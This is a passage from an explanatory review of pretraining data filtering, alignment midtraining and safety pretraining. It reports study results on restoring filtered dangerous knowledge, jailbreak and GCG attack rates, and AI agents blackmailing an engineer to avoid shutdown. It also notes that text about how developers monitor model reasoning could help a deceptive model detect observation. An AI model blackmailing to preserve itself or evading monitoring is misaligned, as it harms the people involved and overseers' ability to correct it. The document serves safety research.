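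They also asked the models common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the answers. Token filtering made correct answers at least ten times less common, and document filtering had a smaller effect. One question was how adults get botulism. The unfiltered model correctly described food contaminated with a bacterium. The document-filtered model also described contaminated food but named the wrong microbes. The model trained with loss masking gave bullying and social media as causes, and the one trained with token removal wrote about cell division.

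These answers show a drawback that doesn't appear in the loss figures. The models hadn't learned that they lacked medical knowledge, so they gave fluent but wrong answers. Such an answer could leave someone with an innocent health question worse off than a refusal would.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, reused this set-up with their own models and measured the damage to neighbouring knowledge more closely. The next table shows how much each filter raised the loss on correct exam answers in models with 1.03 billion parameters:

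| Filter | General subjects | Biology | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
| Token removal | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 |

Token removal raised loss on both biology and medicine more than twice as much as document removal did. With either filter, the rise for biology was about a third of the rise for medicine, so on this measure token filtering is stronger than document filtering but not more selective. This doesn't contradict Rathi and Radford, who compared the methods at equal medical loss. A document filter would have to remove much more text to match token removal on medicine, and its damage to biology could grow faster as it did.

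Rathi and Radford also tested how easily an attacker could restore the knowledge. They fine-tuned each model on medical papers until its loss on such papers matched the unfiltered model's. For comparison, they did the same with a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal representation of the target domain. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, while undoing loss masking took 3 times as many and undoing token removal took 13 times as many.

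In absolute terms, filtering gave little protection. In the models that Glarou and Jaggi trained, the protection from document filtering lasted for only about 100,000 tokens of further training on medical papers, and the protection from token removal lasted for 230,000. The first figure is about the length of a novel, for a model that had trained on roughly 20 billion tokens. But matching the loss doesn't prove that the models had regained the knowledge, since some of the improvement probably came from learning how medical papers are written.

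### Label errors and late filtering

Even the best token classifier disagreed with the sparse autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. To test the effect of such errors, Rathi and Radford flipped labels at random and trained more models. A slight increase in errors made the filter much weaker when there were few to begin with, but had little effect when there were already many. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold, which removes nearly all the target text along with a lot of harmless text. A large enough model can still learn most of the harmless knowledge from the remaining text, though heavier filtering made models somewhat worse at everything.

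When the researchers started filtering 40% of the way through training, the filter was about ten times less effective than when they filtered from the start. This suggests that removing data only in later stages, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro, loses much of the possible benefit of filtering.

### Anthropic's experiment on weapons knowledge

Chen, Tucker and colleagues filtered for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, a real target rather than a stand-in like medicine. They had no labeled documents, so they made a test set by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer questions. The answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions served as the harmless documents. For the harmful ones, they used questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, and a version of the model without refusal training.

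The researchers tried six kinds of classifier. The simplest searched documents for terms on a list, including the names of dangerous substances. A more elaborate one compared two language models, one of them specialized in CBRN text, and flagged a document if the specialized model predicted its text much better than the other did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written description of what to flag, had the highest F1 score, 0.96. A small fine-tuned model scored 0.94 and needed little enough compute to run on the whole corpus.

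When the researchers pre-trained models on the filtered data, the classifiers' test ranking did not predict how well they filtered. The small classifier worked well on its own, but a two-step filter combining it with the top-scoring classifier produced a model that did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suggest that the test documents, all written by a model, differed too much from real web pages. A high score on a classifier test is therefore weak evidence that the filter will work.

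Filtering with the small classifier and the selected threshold reduced accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8% (±0.4 points each). The questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. Filtering therefore cut the score above chance by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. If the models guessed at random on every question they couldn't answer, filtering reduced the share they could answer from about 11.6% to about 7.7%.

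The drop is too large to be noise, but it is modest. The filtered model still had two-thirds of the unfiltered model's knowledge, which was limited to begin with. The figure may slightly overstate the effect, because the researchers tried several thresholds and reported the one with a good trade-off. At that threshold, they found no significant loss in general knowledge, chemistry and biology, mathematics, code or prose.

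One likely reason this filter did so much less than the medical ones is that its target was narrower. Rathi and Radford removed a whole field, including its basic vocabulary, while Anthropic removed a small part of chemistry, biology and physics and left the surrounding knowledge, some of which helps to answer weapons questions.

### Loss of useful science

A developer who wants a bigger effect than Anthropic's can lower the threshold, but Chen, Tucker and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter did most of its damage in chemistry and biology. That is a serious drawback for a model that people use for research, because the scientists it hurts most include those who work on vaccines and antidotes.

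Discarding text can also weaken a model more generally, because large models can learn even from text that a classifier rates as useless. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering (2026)*, which studies quality filters rather than safety filters, reports that using no filter can work best when data is limited. This drawback is minor for a filter that removes 1% of a corpus but considerable for one that removes a fifth.

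Filtering out dangerous knowledge also removes useful science to the extent that the two overlap. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)*, filtering is more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. However, broad domains also contain the most useful science.

### What a model can work out from the rest

Filtering a fact out of the corpus doesn't necessarily make it hard to find or deduce. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested this by training a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia. One filter removed only articles labeled as biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. A stricter filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science. The stricter filter left the model worse at biology than the first did, so the model must have been learning some biology from articles in those related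 fields.

Most of that knowledge was probably stated outright in the remaining articles rather than deduced, since each article had only one label and an article on a disease can contain plenty of biology. Better labels, or filtering by token, would help remove such facts, but not knowledge that a model can derive from general principles.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management (2026)* cites research in which language models inferred facts from information spread across their training data, and lists as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from filtered data. The answer probably depends on the type of knowledge. A chemist can often derive a plausible reaction from textbook principles, but nobody can deduce which of 40 similar strains of a virus spread best in an old experiment. Filtering should work better on knowledge that can't be deduced.

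The experiments in this section provide little evidence on whether a model can deduce information that was filtered out, because none of them tested the models most likely to do so, those that reason at length before answering.

### Small models and stand-in domains

The largest model in Rathi and Radford's study is about 1,500 times smaller than the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3. The effects of training data can reverse across much smaller differences in model size. *The Magic Correlations (2026)* found that choosing web pages for educational quality improved the results of 240-million-parameter models on a test of logical inference but lowered accuracy by 4.4 points at one billion parameters. On science questions, it improved results at both sizes.

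Safety filters may become less effective with scale, because larger models learn more from each example and larger corpora contain more hazardous documents. A filter with 95% recall leaves 5,000 hazardous documents in the corpus from the earlier example, but 50,000 in one ten times as large. Shilov and colleagues cite data-poisoning research in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same is true of learning dangerous facts, larger models will need more accurate filters.

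The medical results show the opposite trend, at least up to 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford's largest model trained on about 30 times as much text as their smallest, so the filter let through far more medical text, yet the slowdown increased. They warn that the trend could reverse in models capable enough to learn from the few samples the filter misses.

Using medicine as a stand-in for weapons knowledge probably makes filtering look better than it would be in practice. Medicine is a large field with clear vocabulary, many examples for training a classifier and established exams. Knowledge of weapons is rare, overlaps heavily with ordinary science and is hard to test safely. The one experiment here with a real target also had the smallest effect. In an online post, O'Brien wrote that the positive results are hard to reconcile with negative ones from OpenAI, and called for more public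 research on how filtering scales.

### When the target changes

Filtering is best suited to dangers that a developer can identify years in advance, because it can't remove knowledge from a model that has already been pre-trained. A developer who discovers a new kind of dangerous knowledge after pre-training has to pay for another full training run or rely on unlearning, refusals and guardrails. Changing a refusal policy, by contrast, only requires repeating post-training.

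Restoring filtered knowledge takes less compute than removing more of it. A developer can continue training the model on the removed documents, which Rathi and Radford expect to be reasonably efficient. The developer could then offer the filtered model to the public and the full one to vetted scientists. However, Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that a model may learn less from such documents after pre-training than during it.

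Anthropic raises a related complaint, that filtering produces "one model with one fixed set of capabilities". Shilov and colleagues propose a way to get two versions from a single training run. They reserve a small part of each layer of the network for a target domain, such as biology. When the model trains on a document labeled as biology, only the reserved weights change. They switch off the reserved weights on some other documents, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. After training, the developer can set the reserved weights to zero and release a model that knows little biology, while keeping the complete version for approved users.

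In the Wikipedia experiment, this method removed more biology than the strict filter did and preserved more of the neighbouring subjects. It required about 5% more compute to reach the same general performance. It also tolerated labeling mistakes, because biology articles that the classifier missed still tended to change mainly the reserved weights. But the developer has to choose the target before training starts, so targeting a danger that nobody foresaw would still require a new training run.

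## What a model knows and what it tends to do

A model can fail to give a dangerous procedure because it never learned the procedure or because it tends to refuse. Knowledge is the facts and skills a model can use correctly when it tries. Propensity is how readily it behaves in a certain way when it is able to. For example, a model that has learned how to make a poison but nearly always refuses to explain it has the knowledge but a low propensity to share it. Propensity can also be high without the knowledge, as when a model readily writes a poison recipe that doesn't work.

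Evaluators increasingly measure what a model can do separately from what it tends to do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats these as two steps, first finding out which dangerous things a system can do and then how likely it is to do them. *PropensityBench* (2025) found little connection between models' propensity for dangerous actions and their rank on a popular test of general ability. *VirtualCrime* (2026), which has models act as attackers in simulated crimes, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out their moves almost equally well but differed widely in their propensity for excessive harm. Both refused at high rates when questioned afterwards, so their refusals didn't reveal this difference.

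### The case for dividing the work

If knowledge and propensity are separate, a developer could filter the corpus to limit what the model knows and use post-training to shape what it tends to do. The argument for this division makes three claims:

1. A harmful answer needs both the knowledge and the propensity to give it.
2. Precise technical knowledge comes from few documents, so a filter can withhold it.
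3. Propensities come from patterns spread across the corpus, so the developer has to train them.

The claims about where knowledge and propensities come from follow a hypothesis from O'Brien and colleagues. Their filter for dangerous biology had worked well, but other researchers had found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to jailbreak. To explain the difference, O'Brien and colleagues suggested that scientific facts are precise and come from a small subset of documents, whereas a model can be toxic or go along with a harmful request without any precise knowledge. They call this speculation, and they proposed it after seeing the results it explains, so it needs testing on other evidence.

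*Position* (2026) argues for a similar separation on different grounds. What counts as aligned behaviour often depends on context and people's preferences, while a limit on capability should hold even when someone is trying hard to get around it.

### How the two methods combine

The claim that a harmful answer needs both knowledge and propensity amounts to a product:

$$P(\text{correct harmful answer}) = P(\text{attempt})\times P(\text{correct}\mid\text{attempt})$$

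Refusal training makes a model attempt harmful answers less often, while filtering makes its attempts less likely to be correct. In the earlier preference-training example, we can split the harmful answer into a correct answer and a wrong attempt. Both keep the reward of −1, so training again multiplies the odds of a refusal by about 55.

| Model | Correct harmful answer | Wrong attempt | Refusal |
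|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, before safety training | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Unfiltered, after safety training | 2.9% | 1.2% | 95.9% |
| Filtered, before safety training | 1% | 69% | 30% |
| Filtered, after safety training | 0.06% | 4.0% | 95.9% |

The two trained models refuse equally often, so counting refusals alone would not show that the unfiltered model gives a correct harmful answer 50 times as often as the filtered one. If a jailbreak stopped both models from refusing, the unfiltered model would answer correctly 71% of the time and the filtered model 1.4% of the time.

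Asking repeatedly also works much better on the unfiltered model. In 100 independent tries, a user has a 95% chance of getting at least one correct answer from it, compared with 6% from the filtered model. The user must then recognise the correct answer. Comparing several answers would help with the unfiltered model, which is right five times out of seven when it attempts an answer. The filtered model gives 69 wrong answers for every correct one.

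The example assumes that filtering doesn't change how often the model refuses before safety training, which may not be true. It also assumes that the reward model penalises wrong and correct answers equally. If the reward model instead gave a garbled procedure a reward of 0 because it is useless, the unfiltered model would, after safety training, write about three wrong answers for every correct one and appear to lack knowledge that it still has.

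### Harm that doesn't need both

Some harmful outputs require almost no special knowledge. Any fluent model can write an insult or encourage someone to hurt themselves, so the risk depends only on its propensity to do so. Wrong answers can also do harm, as when the filtered medical models gave false causes of botulism. The product formula fits best when the danger comes from a correct answer to a hard technical question.

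Knowledge without propensity is also less reassuring when the worry is misuse than when the worry is that the model has goals of its own. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on whether AI systems scheme against their developers, argues that ability alone does create a risk, but one "of a different order", because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. Those people can include criminals, so for misuse the propensity to comply is the problem.

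### Whether dangerous knowledge comes from few documents

Some knowledge clearly appears in only a small set of documents. One sample question from the WMDP biology test is about which mutations appeared consistently when a flu virus spread through the air between mammals in an experiment. Only papers on that research and texts that cite them are likely to contain the answer.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested removing training text from four specialist domains, including virology and cybersecurity. They trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% as many, from each domain. Leaving out the specialist text made the models much worse at predicting text in those domains but barely affected their performance on general text.

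This supports the claim, but Roland and colleagues had assembled each specialist dataset separately, so unlike a developer filtering the web, they knew exactly what to leave out. When they hid the labels on half of the data, the filter treated unlabeled specialist text as general, and filtering worked much worse than their own method, which confines each domain to a removable part of the network.

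Among models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on virology widened with size, but the larger filtered models still predicted virology text better than the smaller ones did. Part of that improvement probably comes from predicting English better in general. The rest may come from general science in the remaining text, which would explain why a model can improve in a domain without training on documents about it.

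Filtering did less well in Chen and colleagues' study, where a weapons filter left two-thirds of the model's above-chance score intact. The claim therefore seems right for specific experimental findings, but weaker for knowledge that a model can assemble from textbooks.

### Text about AI systems changes how models behave

Tice and colleagues changed a propensity by changing the pre-training corpus, which is the main challenge to the claim that developers must train propensities. Besides the filtered and unfiltered models described earlier, they trained two models on the unfiltered corpus with synthetic documents added. These documents, about 1% of the tokens, were written as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and stories. In one set, an AI system in a high-stakes situation chose the aligned action, and in the other, the misaligned one. The documents also explained why the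 system rejected the alternative.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test's 4,174 questions from texts on AI safety. In one question, an AI designing its successor must choose between giving it the developers' goals and secretly making it loyal to the AI's own values. The researchers generated documents about similar scenarios for the 2,671 questions drawn from articles and podcasts, but not for the 1,503 drawn from a textbook.

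The next table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last two columns give results on the article questions after identical SFT and preference training. The prompt in the last column described the model as a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant".

| Pre-training text about AI | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Post-trained, no such prompt | Post-trained, with the prompt |
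|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 34% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% | 28% |
| Misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 9% |

Documents about well-behaved AIs lowered the base model's rate by 36 points, while post-training and the prompt together lowered the unfiltered model's rate by only 11. After the same post-training, the two models still differed by 25 points. If propensities depended only on post-training, that gap should have nearly disappeared.

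The results for filtering alone are much weaker. Its 14-point benefit in the base model shrank to about 6 points after post-training with the prompt. Filtering also added little once the corpus contained documents about well-behaved AIs. The rate was 7% with both and 9% with the documents alone. The experiment therefore mostly supports the claim that filtering is a poor way to change propensities, but it challenges the assumption that only post-training can change them.

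The relevant data also may not need to be spread across the corpus. In another version, Tice and colleagues added about 500 million tokens of documents about well-behaved AIs, or about a thousandth of the total training text, in a final billion tokens of training after mid-training. After post-training with the prompt, this model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, the same rate as the model trained with ten times as many of these documents spread throughout the corpus.

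Post-training was at a disadvantage in this comparison because its safety examples mostly concerned misuse. With the same prompt but without the added documents, OLMo 2 7B chose the misaligned action 8% of the time and Olmo 3 7B 13%. These models differ from Tice and colleagues' in many ways and are much better at mathematics, so we can't tell from these results what caused the low rates. But a developer evidently doesn't need such documents to do well on this test.

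### What the multiple-choice test measures

The model only has to choose between two written options, and the better one is usually obvious to a capable model. Tice and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. This confirms that the two options differ as intended. It also means that a model can score well by recognising the approved answer, even if it would misbehave when it had real tools and something to gain.

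Weak models may also choose partly by position. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest order bias of the four, so some of its apparent misalignment may come from favoring one position. Order bias can't explain the whole difference, but it makes the starting rate of 45% hard to interpret as a propensity to misbehave.

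The overlap between the documents and the test is a bigger concern. Each article question had an average of about 2,800 documents showing an AI making the right choice in a similar situation, which is close to training on the answers. The textbook questions are a better test because they had no matching documents, and the rate on them still fell from 40% to 6%. But the same model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, and both cover standard AI safety topics.

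Tice and colleagues also tried material less closely matched to the test, including classic novels rewritten to include a loyal AI companion. These stories were much less effective than the targeted documents, and the researchers think the difference in similarity to the test may be the reason. But many of the tokens in a story also go to plot and scenery, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of similarity.

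The good behaviour was also easy to undo. When the researchers fine-tuned the four models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, all of them began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The documents about well-behaved AIs did not consistently protect against this.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about misbehaving AIs, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, with no safety training.

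On the multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. In ordinary chat, the two models given documents behaved similarly, and at least as well as the model given neither kind. In tests of AI agents, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have helped by making alignment a more prominent topic for the model. If so, the documents' subject mattered more than the good examples in them. The results are fairly strong evidence that this dataset changes little beyond situations similar to its own, but weaker evidence about better-designed documents.

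### When documents matter and when post-training overrides them

Anthropic had more success with documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent would blackmail an engineer after learning that it was about to be shut down. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

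Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail came mainly from a gap in safety training. Most of Claude 4's safety examples were chats, so when the model had to act as an agent, it fell back on what pre-training had taught it about AIs in stories. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this account.

Post-training can also fill such gaps, but its success depends on what the examples teach. The researchers first fine-tuned Claude on transcripts in which an assistant facing a similar temptation did not misbehave. This lowered the average misbehaviour rate across three tests from 22% to only 15%. When the assistant also reasoned about its values in its responses, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well.

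Documents can also determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained one model on documents that attributed an assistant's cheese preferences to affordability, and another on documents that attributed them to a liking for American culture. They then fine-tuned both models on identical conversations about which cheeses the assistant preferred. Afterward, the first model preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the second gave more pro-American opinions. In a more realistic test, documents and fine-tuning together reduced harmful actions by an agent based on Qwen2.5-32B from 68% to 5%, a much larger reduction than either achieved alone.

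The effect is fragile when later examples conflict with the documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a task in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model on documents about an AI that follows a charter of rules, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%.

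Both versions of the model could still recite the charter, and in conversation they endorsed it about equally often. A few examples had changed the model's behavior without removing its knowledge of the charter or changing its stated preferences. This is unusually clear evidence that a model's propensities can change independently of its knowledge, though it comes from one artificial task, and Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once.

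These results fit the view that documents set a default that models follow where post-training gives no clear guidance, and that clear examples in post-training override it. The original claim that developers must train propensities is therefore roughly right, but some of that training can happen before post-training. Post-training can also change behaviour well beyond the situations in its examples. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, report that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios improved behaviour on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training data.

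The experiments also make it harder to separate knowledge from propensity. A model that learns a claim about how AIs behave from a document may then act on that claim when playing the part of an AI. Filtering out certain knowledge could also make a bad propensity less dangerous. Tice and colleagues suggest removing detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, since a model inclined to deceive could use them to work out when someone is watching.

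### Hacking, persuasion and facts in the prompt

Hacking doesn't fit the division well because much of the skill comes from ordinary programming, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Under the product formula, Moonshot's removal of security data would reduce correct harmful answers by only about a tenth, compared with a 50-fold reduction in the invented example. A pre-training filter might do better, but Anthropic warns that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

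A filter can still remove some specifics, such as working attack code for a particular program. The developer has to rely on refusals and guardrails for the rest. The models tested in *PropensityBench* tended to be more prone to dangerous actions in cybersecurity than in most other domains, so the area where filtering helps least may also be one where post-training has more risk left to reduce.

Persuasion is even harder to filter. A model can learn it from novels, advertisements, speeches and everyday arguments, and removing all of these would leave little of the corpus. Developers also cannot train the model never to persuade, because people want help with job applications and health campaigns. Post-training has to target the harmful forms, such as lying to someone or exploiting their distress, and recognising them often depends on facts outside the conversation.

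*VirtualCrime* reports that the most sophisticated behaviour in its simulations involved deception and coordination, while technical acts made up at most 3.3% of any attacker's actions. It argues that such social behaviour is harder to train away than technical knowledge. How often a behaviour occurs is weak evidence of how hard it is to change, though the claim may still be true. Anthropic's automated researchers did make large gains on deception benchmarks, though those benchmarks tested a much narrower problem than manipulation.

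Filtering loses much of its effect when the prompt supplies the facts. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous information that a user pasted in or a search tool retrieved. In the three-outcome example, suppose a pasted document raised the filtered model's starting probability of a correct answer from 1% to 40%, while its probability of refusing stayed at 30%. After safety training, the model would give a correct harmful answer 2.3% of the time, nearly as often as the unfiltered model, which would do so 2.9% of the time.

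A user who has to find the document gets less help from the model, though help with understanding and applying it could still matter. With a search tool, the model can find the document itself. The developer of a hosted model can restrict what the tool returns, but someone running an open-weight model can connect it to any source.

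## Whether a model must know harm to refuse it

A filtered model depends on its refusal training as much as any other model does when a user pastes dangerous text into the prompt. Some researchers worry that filtering makes this training less effective, because a model that was never trained on harmful material may not recognise a harmful request. If so, combining filtering with refusal training would achieve less than the product formula suggests, because the filtered model would try to answer harmful requests more often.

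### Meta's choice for Llama 2

Meta made a version of this argument for its open-weight Llama 2 models. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta excluded some sites with a lot of personal information from the pre-training data but did no other filtering. Meta wanted the models to be more useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, and it wanted to avoid accidentally removing text about some demographic groups, which heavy filtering can do. It also wrote that this choice let the chat version "generalize more effectively during safety tuning with fewer examples".

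The paper cites three earlier studies for this last point. It adds that models trained on less heavily filtered data needed fewer examples to become reasonably safe, but it gives no numbers and doesn't name the models. Meta did stop collecting safety demonstrations after a few thousand, because the model was already writing detailed safe responses. Nobody can tell whether the unfiltered data was the reason without a filtered Llama 2 for comparison.

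There was also little toxic text to remove. A classifier rated only about 0.2% of the sampled English documents as more likely toxic than not. Even so, the base models were no less toxic than rival models, and Meta thought its light filtering might be the reason. Meta warned developers to deploy the models only after significant safety tuning.

### What toxicity filters take away

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) measured what a model loses when its developer filters out toxic text. The researchers pre-trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4, a large collection of web pages. They scored each document from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, a tool that rates text for insults, threats and profanity, and removed those above a threshold. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

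They then fine-tuned each model to identify toxic text and tested it on four sets of examples. In a separate test, they measured how often the models wrote toxic text themselves. The table shows the average change relative to the model trained on all the data:

| Filter | Data kept | Identifying toxic text | Writing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse filter | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Remove scores above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
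| Remove scores above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Remove scores above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

Filtering reduced models' ability to identify toxic text much less than it reduced toxic writing, but the loss was mainly on hard cases. With the strictest filter, accuracy fell from 91.1% to 90.2% on the ToxiGen test and from 84.2% to 75.6% on the last round of DynaHate, a set of adversarial examples. Fine-tuning on labeled examples did not make up for what the filter removed.

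The smaller amount of training data can't easily explain this. When Longpre and colleagues removed low-quality text instead, toxicity identification improved by 1.8% even though only 46% of the data remained. But identifying toxic text is a different task from refusing a request, and none of these models had refusal training.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and added toxic text. They trained one-billion-parameter Olmo models on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up 0% to 25% of the training data, which therefore grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice.

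Their hypothesis concerns how a network stores concepts. Suppose each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, written as a vector $v_i$ of length 1. A network has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other:

$$E_i = \max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

An overlap of 0 means a concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and an overlap of 1 means it shares a line with another one. With 12 concepts in 4 dimensions, even the best arrangement leaves an overlap of at least $\sqrt{(12-4)/(11\times 4)}\approx 0.43$. In a toy network of this size, concepts that were rare in the training data overlapped more with others, and adding data about them reduced the overlap. If toxicity works the same way, a model that has read little toxic text can't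 suppress toxicity without disturbing other concepts.

Results from the Olmo models gave some support to this. Simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity recognised toxic text better when 4chan made up 25% of the training corpus. The average gain was only about one percentage point, but the classifiers were very accurate on more parts of the network.

The researchers then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. One was steering, which shifts the activity of 30 attention heads away from toxicity while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. The table gives the toxicity of the models' output on ToxiGen prompts, from 0 to 100:

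| Treatment | No 4chan | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| SFT and DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model, but after every treatment it was the less toxic of the two. The DPO result matters most for developers, because DPO is a standard post-training method and the gap is 11 points. With SFT alone, the gap is under 2 points.

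Strong steering also made the 4chan model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its loss to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the clean model. This doesn't account for the 4chan model's advantage, since with weak steering it was less toxic on this test than the strongly steered clean model and had a loss of only 2.65.

The results are weaker evidence about refusing harmful requests, because the SFT and DPO data were general-purpose and the main tests measured the tone of the output. Li and colleagues ran one test with 200 harmful requests, using an automated attack called GCG that searches for strings of text that make a model comply. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the 4chan model. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%, a difference of 15 requests that could be due to chance.

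In the study, the benefit of steering peaked at about 10% 4chan data, roughly 50 times the 0.2% of documents that Meta found to be toxic in its corpus. The study varied the 4chan share in steps of five percentage points, which is too coarse to show whether removing that last 0.2% makes a model harder to train. Its results are therefore also not a case against all toxicity filtering.

### Explaining harm instead of deleting it

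Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tested compliance with harmful requests directly. Their approach to the pre-training corpus has four steps:

1. Filtering. A GPT-4 model scored a sample of about 10,000 web texts from 0 (harmless) to 5. The researchers trained a small classifier on these scores and used it alongside a 7-billion-parameter language model to score the rest, keeping the higher of the two scores.
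2. Rephrasing. Another model rewrote texts with scores of 1 to 3 in styles such as podcasts and classroom lectures, adding context about why the subject is sensitive. A web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child.
3. Refusals and moral education. Texts with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which someone asks for something harmful and the other speaker declines and explains why. The researchers then turned these dialogues into articles that teach the same lesson.
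4. Harmfulness tags. The researchers inserted a special warning token at 5% of the positions in unsafe text. When the model later writes a response, a method called SafeBeam checks how likely this token is to come next and drops the half of the candidate continuations where it is most likely.

Only the first step is data filtering. The others reintroduce subjects that the filter removed.

The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and gave them all nearly the same post-training, including examples of refusals. They then fine-tuned each model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and measured how often it complied with requests from four sets of harmful prompts:

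| Pre-training data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only texts scored 0 | 43.8% |
| With rephrased texts added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With moral education added | 20.0% |
| With tags and SafeBeam added | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the model comply with harmful requests more often, and the entire reduction came from the other steps. Rephrasing lowered the compliance rate by 10.2 percentage points, refusals lowered it by another 8.5, moral education by 5.1 and the tags by 11.6. Moral education thus had the smallest effect of the four, although Maini and colleagues credit it with the largest. They added the steps in only one order, so a step might have appeared more or less useful if it had come earlier. The reduction from the tags also depends on SafeBeam, which changes how the model generates text, so it reflects more than what the model learned.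 When the researchers introduced the tags only in fine-tuning, the compliance rate was about 30%.

The evidence for the worry is weak because it rests on a five-point gap between the first two rows, with no error range. The effect of rephrasing is larger and more informative. The rephrased texts describe harmful subjects without showing a model refusing anything, so the drop suggests that reading about harm does help. But these texts also explain why things are wrong, and that explanation could have helped more than the exposure.

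Before the mathematics fine-tuning, Maini and colleagues found attack success rates near zero both for the model trained on unfiltered data and for the one that had gone through all the steps. Both had learned to refuse, and the difference appeared only when this unrelated training weakened the refusals. The ablation is therefore better evidence of how well refusals last than of whether a model can learn them.

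### When to introduce the explanations

A model may not need to read about harm from the beginning. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) kept the data and model size the same and varied when models switched from harmless text to a corpus with rephrased texts and refusals. One model used this corpus from the start, two switched to it after 20% and 60% of their 600 billion tokens, and a fourth trained only on harmless text. The researchers ran the experiment both with and without tags.

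With ordinary sampling, the base models that switched at 20% or 60% complied least with harmful prompts, and the one that never switched complied most. The models that switched midway also did best after instruction tuning, and the one that switched at 20% did best after fine-tuning on mathematics. With SafeBeam, switching at 0% was best at all three stages, probably because the model had more time to learn what the tag means. But against GCG attacks, SafeBeam worked best in the models that switched at 20% or 60%, and with ordinary sampling the timing made no clear difference.

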